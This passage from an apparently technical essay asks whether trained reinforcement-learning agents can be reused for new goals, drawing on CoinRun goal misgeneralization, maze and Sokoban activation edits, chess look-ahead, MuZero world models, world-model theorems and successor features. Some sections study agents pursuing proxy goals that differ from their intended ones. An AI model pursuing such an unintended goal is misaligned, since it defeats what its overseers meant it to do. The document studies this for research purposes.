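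The CoinRun agent's running and jumping didn't depend on pursuing the coin, so skill can be separated from the intended goal. But the separation was accidental, and the experiment didn't provide a way to choose the next goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after mistakes had happened, and further investigation suggested that this state didn't represent the coin. If so, an owner who wanted coins would first have to train the network to detect them. The skill may also be narrower than it looks, since an agent that always runs right gets little practice at clearing the same obstacles from the other side.

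It isn't clear where in this agent the goal is. The agent was trained with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to the end of the level, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. They then made the end wall permeable. If the actor had been aiming for the states the critic valued most, it would have stopped at the wall, but it went through and kept going right in all 114 cases. Editing the critic would not change the finished agent's behavior, because only the actor controls what the agent does.

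Another of their games suggests that an agent can come to pursue a means as an end. The agent needed keys to open chests and earned points only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A planner of the kind Wentworth describes would look for a key only when it had a chest to open. This agent behaves more as if it had a separate urge to collect keys, and an agent driven by separate urges would have no single goal slot.

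Preventing the CoinRun failure takes only a small change to the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. But these changes are made during training, and someone who wants to reuse an existing agent starts after training is over. The closest thing to a remedy in that case comes from a CoinRun agent that kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward there. It turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. How much work this saves depends on how much extra learning the agent needs compared with training a new one.

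### Moving the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained 15 networks to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one that was trained with the cheese always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

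Three distances predicted the agent's choice at the fork with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still helped predict the choice after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent that compared routes would choose based only on the number of steps, so this one seems to respond partly to how close the cheese is in a straight line.

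Halfway through, the network has converted the picture of the maze into 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, high numbers mark the position of the cheese. To check that the network uses these 11 channels, Mini and colleagues replaced them with copies from other mazes. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Because some actions changed even with the cheese in the same place, the channels must carry a little other information too.

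They then changed a single number out of 32,768, setting one position in one channel to 5.5. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the probability $p_i$ of each correct step on the direct path to a chosen square and calculated the geometric mean:

$$P = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_t\right)^{1/t}$$

Averaged over the squares of 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, $P$ was 0.647 when they edited the one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are not success rates. If a square ten steps away had a $P$ of exactly 0.647, the agent would go straight there 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% with a $P$ of 0.695, and in the other runs it could still arrive after a detour.

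Part of the shortfall arises because the search missed some of the parts of the network that track cheese. Such parts must exist, since placing real cheese on a square worked better than any edit. The rest comes from the agent's habits. It was harder to steer to squares far from the path to the top-right corner, and it sometimes ignored the edited location just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Someone who found every part that tracks cheese and wanted to reuse the network would still have to deal with the agent's tendency to head for the corner.

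*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) suggests that information is similarly spread out in a language model. It reports tests that replaced the model's activations with those from a run where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Replacing them in one layer changed the action in none of 456 runs, while replacing them in every layer always changed it. But replacing the activations in every layer is close to showing the model a different situation, so it hardly counts as an edit.

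The maze edit also may not change the agent's goal. The edited channel marks where the cheese is, so a high number there works like a false sighting, which can change where the agent goes without changing what it seeks. Mini and colleagues' other edits fit this reading. When they subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, the agent usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the same difference didn't make it seek cheese more often.

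A false sighting may be enough if the salvager's new task is to get the agent to a particular square, but it doesn't help if she wants the agent to avoid a square or visit every square once.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Better evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for 250 million steps on boards with four boxes and four targets. The agent had no built-in planner, unlike MuZero, which runs a planning algorithm on a learned model of its game. But the Sokoban agent's network does feed its results back into itself several times before each move. Vendrov accepted more of Wentworth's argument from subproblems for networks that do this.

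Bush and colleagues fitted simple classifiers (probes) to the agent's activations at each square. The probes could predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends at once, and the agent replaced some that turned out to be blocked. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move.

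To test whether the agent acts on these routes, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. They added the probes' directions to the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and point to the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random probes, and the results varied widely.

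| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same edit, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same edit, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These edits changed the route and left the goal alone. The boxes still ended up on the targets.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a similar network. The network has 96 channels, each a grid that matches the board, and 59 of them store parts of the plan. A high number on a square of a "right" channel means a box or the agent will move right from there. The network begins with short segments next to the boxes and the targets. Repeated patterns of weights lengthen these segments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from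 the targets, and extend them more readily in a straight line than around a turn. Obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked segment and erase it. If there are two possible routes for a box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what the 59 channels carried from one step to the next cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Rewriting the channels for box movements made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases.

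Some of this machinery would probably work with a new destination. The targets differ from level to level, so the agent has to read them off the board, and the weights that lengthen a route work the same way wherever it leads. They also work on much larger boards. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied these weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level. Writing a false target into the network and hiding the real ones might therefore make the agent push boxes to other squares. That experiment would be more informative than changing the route.

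The agent's preference for short routes is much harder to rewrite. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step in training, but its stored plan doesn't record how long a route is. Segments grow at a limited speed, so a short route usually joins up first and then suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. But no number in the network stands for "shorter is better", so nobody can reverse the preference by changing one. If the new goal were to push every box as far as possible, the planner's tendency to complete short routes first would work against that goal.

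The network's generality also comes partly from its design. It applies the same weights at every square, so what it learns about pushing a box in one corner applies everywhere else on the board. Because this sharing is built in rather than learned, the result is weaker evidence for Wentworth's claim that training tends to find general planners on its own.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with a search that programmers wrote. The network was trained on examples from an earlier version's searches. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied whether the network looks ahead by itself. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, so their results apply to hard tactical positions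 and may not hold for ordinary play.

In each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that affected which move was best. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the network while it worked on the original. One square had an unusually large effect: the one the player would move to on their second turn, after the opponent's reply. Copying its activations lowered the odds of the correct first move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Copying those of the most influential remaining square would reduce it only to about 37%.

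The network also contains parts that follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the researchers blocked the relevant parts from passing on the effects of that later move, the correct first move became much less likely in 60% of puzzles. A probe identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

The parts that follow piece movements would be as useful for keeping pawns as for winning, like the rules of movement in Xu's Stockfish example. The stored future moves are less promising because they are the best moves for winning. Jenner and colleagues also don't describe the algorithm precisely enough to show where the network ranks outcomes, so someone who wanted it to keep pawns instead would have no obvious place to make that change.

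Redirecting the look-ahead might not be enough to change the move the network plays. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles whose solutions the network seems to find and then lose, and argues that learned priors can override look-ahead. If so, a network with a new target for its look-ahead could still play the move its priors favour.

### What counts as search

Whether these networks search depends partly on how search is defined. Jenner and colleagues reserve the term for comparing several lines of play, which they didn't test for. Cruz (2025) later found evidence, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, that Leela's network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

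Bush and colleagues define planning in a way that doesn't require an explicit world model. An agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. Their tests of the last condition are strong, but their evidence of evaluation is weaker because it consists largely of examples in which the agent drops a bad route.

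Taufeeque and colleagues call their Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal of its own by internal reasoning. They compare the numbers in its path channels to estimates of how good each move is, but note that the numbers leave out the penalty for a long route, which ordinary estimates of future reward would include. Someone who thinks a mesa-optimiser must represent its whole objective could reasonably reject the label.

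None of this looks much like A*. The Sokoban network has no list of junctions ordered by score, and its planner is spread across more than half of the channels instead of being confined to one component. This makes finding the search, the second step of Wentworth's plan, harder than the maze examples suggested.

How well a network plans is also a poor guide to how easily someone can redirect it. Someone can move the cheese-seeking network's target by changing one number, without first showing that the network plans. Leela's network has much clearer look-ahead, but no known place to put a different goal. For reuse, it may be more practical to ask which internal numbers determine the destination and which destinations they can represent.

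### Agents that receive their goal as input

Another approach is to design the agent so that its goal can be changed. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). They trained agents in XLand, a collection of simulated 3D worlds with objects to find, carry and fight over. At every moment the agent receives its view of the world and a formula for its goal, which can be a combination of conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or a choice between alternatives. One agent trained on 700,000 games with different goals, landscapes and opponents.

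The goal of an XLand task stays the same throughout, but the same agent can receive a different goal formula for the next task. The finished agent scored at least some reward in every test level that a person could solve, and it performed well at Capture the Flag, a game it had not encountered in training. Its designers made the goal an input, so redirecting the agent did not require finding a planner or editing an activation.

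The goal input alone can't explain the result. In CoinRun the coin was in plain view, but the agent ignored it because running right always worked. When the coin was placed elsewhere in a small share of training levels, the same kind of network learned to use it. If XLand's designers had supplied the formula but never changed the goal, training would have given the agent no reason to use the formula. Varying the goals isn't enough either, because an agent that faced a thousand different goals with no sign of which one applied could only learn whatever worked best on average, or explore until something seemed to work. When the goals vary and the agent is told which one applies, training connects the goal input to the rest of the agent, and people can then control the agent by changing that input.

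XLand therefore shows that one network can combine general skills with a changeable goal, but not that training for a single goal would produce the same thing. The goal input also accepts only formulas that combine relations such as being near something, being on it, holding it or seeing it, so nobody could use it to ask for the tallest possible tower.

Stooke and colleagues report that on new tasks the agents didn't already do well, 100 million extra training steps, or about 30 minutes of computing on their equipment, could greatly improve performance, while training from scratch often failed completely. That suggests a high $R$, at least for agents whose earlier training covered many goals. Some of the agents' heuristics also carried over between goals. For example, an agent would temporarily remove another player from the game for holding an object that mattered to the agent's goal, whatever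 that player was trying to do.

*Editing the Goal* (2026) tries to change the target of a robot controller that follows written instructions. It leaves the instruction unchanged and edits the network's internal state for the word that names the goal. It also replaces the internal state for the whole instruction, and then for the camera images, to test whether information about the goal has spread beyond that word. This is closer to redirecting the agent than a false sighting is, but it relies on a controller that already accepts different goals.

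*Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) needs no such input. It freezes a trained policy for a team of robots and uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy, which steers the robots by editing the first one's activations. It uses the same editing method for different target behaviours and changes the reward. The robots keep their original skills, but the steering policy has to learn which edits produce the new behaviour, and it receives information about the robots and their surroundings while it learns. Some of the competence at the new task may therefore come from the steering policy, and its training has to count towards $C_{\text{reuse}}$.

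## How much of the world a single goal forces an agent to learn

The XLand agents could take on a new goal because they had trained on so many. Anyone reusing an agent trained for one goal has to check its world model as well as its planner, since a planner cannot pursue something the model leaves out. In small artificial worlds, researchers can prove a good deal about how much an agent has to learn to pursue one goal well.

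Researchers usually describe such a world as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. For every state and action, it specifies the probability of each possible next state and the reward that the agent receives. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the agent's earlier history makes no difference. The value of a policy $\pi$ in a state $s$ is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on:

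$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid \pi,\ s_0 = s\,\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

### A corridor with a lamp

For example, an agent might be in a corridor of five cells, with the exit in cell 5. The corridor has a lamp, and its switch is in cell 2. The agent can step left, step right or press. Pressing in cell 2 turns the lamp on or off, and pressing anywhere else does nothing. Each state consists of the agent's cell and whether the lamp is on, so there are ten states.

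Suppose the agent earns one point for stepping into the exit and nothing for anything else. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy has a value of 1 in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 2 and 0.729 in cell 1, whether the lamp is on or off. The agent can therefore merge each pair of states that differ only in the lamp and plan with five states. In the merged model, pressing the switch uses up a step and changes nothing, and the agent's rewards will always match what this model predicts.

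The merged model is not enough for the goal of lighting the lamp. "Cell 2" now covers two situations, one where the agent should press and one where it shouldn't, so nobody can write the new goal in terms of the five states. Here the agent has no concept of the target, which is worse than having a rough one, as with customer satisfaction in Wentworth's plan. The model still contains the route to cell 2, so an owner who knew about the switch would only need to add a little. But an agent that had to discover the switch would need new experience, and its habit of stepping right would keep taking it away from the switch.

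The agent's model can leave out the lamp only because the lamp has no effect on the exit. If the exit opened only when the lamp was on, an agent rewarded for leaving would have to learn how the switch works, and it could also use its model for the lamp goal. A single goal can force an agent to learn a great deal if many things affect whether the goal is achieved. A goal can also require even less than the five-state model. In the original corridor, "always step right" is the best policy everywhere, and an agent can follow it without any model.

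### Models that only get the values right

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of economy into a principle for designing agents. An agent has limited capacity, so it should spend that capacity on whatever affects its estimates of value. To test whether a model $m$ does enough, assign a number $V(s)$ to every state and look one step ahead under some policy:

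$$(T^{\pi}_m V)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r_m(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_m(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

This is the Bellman update, the basic step in calculating values. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions $V$ if they give the same update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

In the corridor, we can treat the merged model as one in which the lamp never changes. It agrees with the true model whenever the policy and the function both ignore the lamp. The two models stop being equivalent if we add a policy that presses the switch and a function that is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. In cell 2 with the lamp off, the true model then gives an update of $\gamma$, while the merged model gives 0.

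The choice of policies matters just as much. If the only policy in the set is "always step right", a model can be wrong about everything that happens when the agent steps left. It could even predict that stepping left from cell 1 leads to the exit. The model would still give the right value for always stepping right, but anyone who planned with it would set off in the wrong direction.

Grimm argues that designers who accept value equivalence can use simpler models, which save computation and memory without losing performance. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a small model may be enough for a restricted set of policies and value functions and still be inadequate as a simulator of the world. Even *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), which is about agents meant for many tasks, requires only that a model capture the properties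 relevant to its purpose. Simplifying a model in this way can make it harder to reuse, because it may lack whatever was irrelevant to its original purpose.

### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

MuZero, the game-playing program that plans with a learned model, is a good place to look for such gaps. Its model converts the current state of the game into a list of numbers, then predicts the next list and the reward for each action. Another part of the network predicts the value of the position and the moves that the search will favour. Training corrects the predicted rewards, values and moves, but does not require the model to predict what the screen will look like. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), this training is closely related to learning a model that gives correct values but need not be accurate about anything else.

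In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurately the resulting models predict values. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole, 100,000 steps), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander, 1 million steps) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout (500,000 steps), and saved copies of each agent during training. They then compared the discounted reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with what the game would actually give.

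The models were most accurate on the agents' own behaviour. Their errors were close to zero a few steps ahead and grew as they predicted further, up to the 10 steps (5 in Breakout) used in training. He et al. then tested the models on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. This held in all three games and seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

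They also used each saved model to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages of training. Every model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies the agent learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

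In the experiment most relevant to reuse, He and colleagues ran a search on MuZero's learned model without the policy and value networks that normally guide it. They gave all moves equal weight instead of weighting them by the policy network's output, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. For comparison, they ran the same search on the true rules of each game. In Cart Pole, the search on the learned model worked to some degree but did far worse than the search on the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, the search on the learned model failed completely.

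Restoring the policy network's suggestions helped. Measurements in Cart Pole suggest this was because they kept the search among familiar moves, where the model made smaller errors. MuZero's model is therefore partly specific to its agent. Someone who used the model alone with a different planner would lose the guidance that kept the search away from the model's mistakes.

All of these tests kept the original reward. A new goal would probably be harder, since it calls for unfamiliar actions and MuZero's model predicts only the old reward. But the tests used small networks in three simple games without randomness, and He and colleagues don't extend their conclusions to other designs. They suggest that models trained to reconstruct what the agent sees may generalise better when data is scarce, because the training signal is richer. Such models would also be more likely to include the lamp.

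### What an agent with many goals has to learn

An agent that succeeds at many goals must learn more about its world than an agent with a single goal needs to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone can reconstruct the transition probabilities of such an agent's world by watching what it chooses to do when given different goals.

Their theorem covers worlds with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, takes a goal as input and doesn't act at random. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach cell 2, press, and have the lamp come on next", or a choice between several sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must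 be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat P$ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a transition has a probability of 0.3 and an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate at depth 101, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true probability. If the agent achieves only 10% of the best possible rate, the same guarantee requires a depth of 901. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have learned its world accurately if it retains some competence at very long tasks.

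The bound is weak for rare events. When $P$ is 0.001, it allows the first agent an error nearly five times as large as $P$, so the agent may never have learned that the event can happen. This matters to a new owner whose goal depends on something the old goals rarely involved.

### Recovering a probability from the agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the switch in the corridor is faulty, so that a press changes the lamp only some of the time. The agent has learned how often, and an outsider wants to find out. To meet the theorem's conditions, suppose also that the agent can step back out of the exit. The outsider gives it a goal with two alternatives:

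- step left first, then press the switch ten times with the lamp off and have it come on at most $k$ times;
- step right first, then do the same and have it come on more than $k$ times.

The first step only shows which alternative the agent has chosen, because the agent can always walk back to the switch. If a press works 30% of the time, the chances are as follows.

| $k$ | At most $k$ presses work | More than $k$ work | Best first step |
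|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Right |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Right |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Right |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Left |

An agent that makes the best choice changes direction at $k = 3$. The outsider subtracts 0.5 from 3, divides by the ten presses and gets an estimate of 0.25. With 100 presses, the agent changes direction at $k = 30$ and the estimate is 0.295. The outsider doesn't need to inspect the network or watch the agent press the switch.

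A less reliable agent gives a less precise estimate. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the agent may take the worse alternative whenever it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This condition holds at both $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, so the change of direction could come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35. More presses narrow this range.

The method fails for agents whose goals always concern the very next state, a case Richens and colleagues consider. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If two buttons each light a lamp with the same probability, pressing either is optimal, whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so the outsider can't infer anything about the probability from the agent's choices. With longer goals, the outsider sets the number $k$ that the agent has to compare its chances with, and can measure the probability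 by varying $k$ and observing what the agent chooses.

### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and averaged the errors in the recovered probabilities.

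| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped only when the agent had more knowledge to reveal. An agent that spreads 10,000 steps over 100 combinations of state and action tries each one about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03, so most of the error remaining in the best case probably came from inaccuracies in what the agents themselves had learned.

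Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these agents, but the procedure still worked well on average. This is encouraging for using it on imperfect agents. However, the agents in the experiment already had explicit world models and planned with them. The results show that the procedure can recover such a model from an agent's choices, but not how well it would work on a large network trained without an explicit world model.

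The theorem also doesn't establish how an agent uses its knowledge. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes the transition probabilities, but they say explicitly that this doesn't show the agent uses them to plan. The word "contain" in the paper's later title is therefore more accurate than "need" in the conference version's title, *General agents need world models*. A huge list of directions for every possible goal would satisfy the theorem just as well as the map of the town. Someone could read the knowledge off the list, but it wouldn't necessarily be a component that anyone could take out.

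### Why this doesn't rescue the single-goal agent

The theorem and the corridor example are compatible. An agent that always heads for the exit doesn't succeed at goals involving the lamp, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition and may not know about the switch.

A policy for one goal contains little information compared with a full description of the world. In one of the 20-state worlds, such a policy can consist of a choice among five actions in each state. There are $5^{20}$ of these policies, so learning which one the agent follows gives at most about 46 bits of information. The world can have as many as 400 independent probabilities, since each of the 100 combinations of state and action can have five outcomes whose probabilities sum to 1. That leaves roughly one bit for every nine probabilities. An agent that pursues many goals provides more information because it has a separate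 policy for each goal.

A trained network may contain more than its policy reveals. The Sokoban network stored routes that it later dropped, which an observer who saw only its moves would miss. So the count limits what someone can learn from a single-goal agent's behaviour. It also shows that an agent can succeed at one goal without a full model of the world, but not that training will leave the rest of that model out.

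Even a complete set of transition probabilities may not be enough to make the agent useful somewhere else. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in its world without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. If a pump and a warning light always come on together, the agent can predict both perfectly. But to work in a building with a broken light, it would need to know that the pump doesn't depend on the light.

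### Agents that guess and agents that can't see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. It first allows agents to act partly at random, which makes the estimates less precise. With $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 101, the error bound rises from 0.07 to 0.11. The proof also requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that chose between the outsider's two alternatives by tossing a coin would achieve at least half of the best success rate and reveal nothing.

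Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can't see the full state. He calls it counterintuitive that the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals refer to the real states, and because an agent with unlimited time can wander at random until it has pressed the switch often enough. Its only intelligent decision is its initial bet on how many presses will work, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that couldn't tell states apart could do perfectly well without knowing the world. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking time.

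The lack of a time penalty matters in practice because most real agents have deadlines or costs. Without a penalty, the chance of success in these goals depends only on the transition in question, so the agent's first step is easy to interpret. If delays were penalized, the agent's choice would also depend on how long each alternative takes.

In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a different kind of model for agents that see only part of their world, one that predicts what the agent will observe. They assume that the outsider can restart the world and put the agent through the same history again. Slightly inexact restarts add only a small, bounded error. This assumption would suit an agent that runs in a simulator better than one that works in an office.

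Each bet in the table above combines many sequences of successes and failures, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of presses. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two sequences are enough for the original result to hold, provided the agent doesn't act at random. For example, the agent might choose between having the lamp come on twice in a row and having it fail five times in a row. The error then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the general bound of Richens and colleagues. An agent can therefore be a good deal less general than they assumed and still have to learn its world.

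### The price of preparing for every goal

If general knowledge is useful, a designer might want every agent to have it. Research on reward-free exploration measures how much data an agent would need to acquire it. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a setting in which the agent first explores without any reward. It must collect enough data to compute a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward function someone supplies afterwards.

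*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the number of attempts this requires grows with the square of the number of states. The proof allows for an unlimited number of reward functions, and its authors left open whether a smaller number chosen in advance would need less data. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) makes the comparison possible. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in each attempt and $\epsilon$ the permitted loss of reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the data requirements are

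$$\text{every reward:}\ \ \frac{S^2 A H^3}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{one reward, or a limited list:}\ \ \frac{S A H^3}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{S^2 A H^4}{\epsilon}$$

In the worst case, any method needs at least the amount on the left, and the amount on the right is enough for the paper's algorithm. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the term with $\epsilon^2$ dominates on the right, and preparing for every reward then takes about $S$ times as much, or about 1,000 times as much in a world with 1,000 states.

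Counting what the agent has to learn suggests why the factor is $S$. A full model needs a probability for every combination of state, action and next state, or $S^2A$ numbers. To pursue one known goal, the agent only needs to know how good each action is in each state, or $SA$ numbers. For the corridor, with its ten states and three actions, a full model takes 300 numbers, while pursuing one goal takes 30.

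The thousandfold figure, however, applies only at extreme accuracy, when $\epsilon$ is well below $1/(SH)$. With 1,000 states, 20 steps and a permitted loss of 0.01, the last term dominates and the formulas guarantee only about a fivefold saving. Both formulas also describe the hardest possible worlds, where an action might lead to any state. In a corridor or a town, each action leads to one of a few neighbouring places, and an agent that uses this fact can learn a full model from much less experience.

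The formula on the right is the same for one reward as for a limited list, apart from the logarithms. A designer who can foresee roughly which goals an agent might need to serve later may therefore need little more data to prepare for a few hundred of them than for one. This helps a salvager less, because she inherits whatever data the agent's original training provided. By the same formula, training a fresh agent for her one new goal would also take little data, which lowers $R$.

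### Storing totals in place of a model

Successor features are a compromise between a policy for one goal and a model for all of them. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced the method. The designer picks a few measurable quantities, or features, and assumes that every goal is a weighted sum of them. For each policy, the agent learns the discounted total of each feature that it can expect from following that policy. If $\phi_t$ is the list of features at step $t$ and $w$ the list of weights, then

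$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_t \;\middle|\; s,a\right], \qquad Q^{\pi}_w(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

where $Q^{\pi}_w$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. Changing the goal means changing $w$, and the agent can value each of its old policies under the new goal with a single multiplication.

Suppose a delivery robot has two features, parcels delivered and flower beds trampled. It has stored two policies. Under policy A it delivers 10 parcels and tramples 4 flower beds, and under policy B it delivers 3 parcels and tramples none. Under a third policy, which takes the footpath, it would deliver 7 parcels and trample none, but it has never learned that policy.

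| Policy | Parcels, beds | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 3, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Footpath, not stored | 7, 0 | 7 | 7 |

When the owner cares only about parcels, the robot follows A and does as well as possible. When each trampled bed loses two points, the robot can tell that A is now a poor choice and switches to B without further training. But B scores 3, while the footpath would score 7. The footpath beats A whenever the penalty per bed is more than three quarters of a point. The robot has no record of the footpath because A was better under its original goal.

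The robot can switch between its stored policies by taking, at each step, the action with the highest value under any of them. Researchers call this generalised policy improvement. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) gives the guarantee that the result is at least as good as the best stored policy. The robot is therefore guaranteed at least 3 points, and might do better by following A along stretches without flower beds. How much better depends on which policies it has stored, and *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) covers how to choose a good set.

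The weights are close to an ideal goal slot for a salvager, because they are a short list of numbers with known meanings. But the salvager is limited by the features and the stored policies. If the new owner wants a quiet robot and noise isn't among the features, there is no weight to change. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold for goals that no weighting of the features can express exactly. Even so, a robot whose totals leave out noise can't tell which of its policies is quieter, just as the agent in the corridor couldn't tell whether the lamp was on. The robot would also need more training, or a model of the streets to plan with, to find the footpath, because the totals for A and B record how much each policy delivers and tramples but not where else the robot could have gone.

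## Whether different goals lead to the same machinery

The delivery robot never learned the footpath because its first goal gave it no reason to. Other abilities may be useful for almost any goal. A robot that delivers parcels, one that inspects drains and one that carries ransom notes all need to find their way, predict traffic and notice when a plan is failing. If training produces such abilities no matter which goal it rewards, they are called convergent, and an agent with a bad goal should have them too. This seems to mean that a new owner could use them.

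This argument joins a claim about training to a claim about reuse, and the first has better support than the second.

### An attractor for ability

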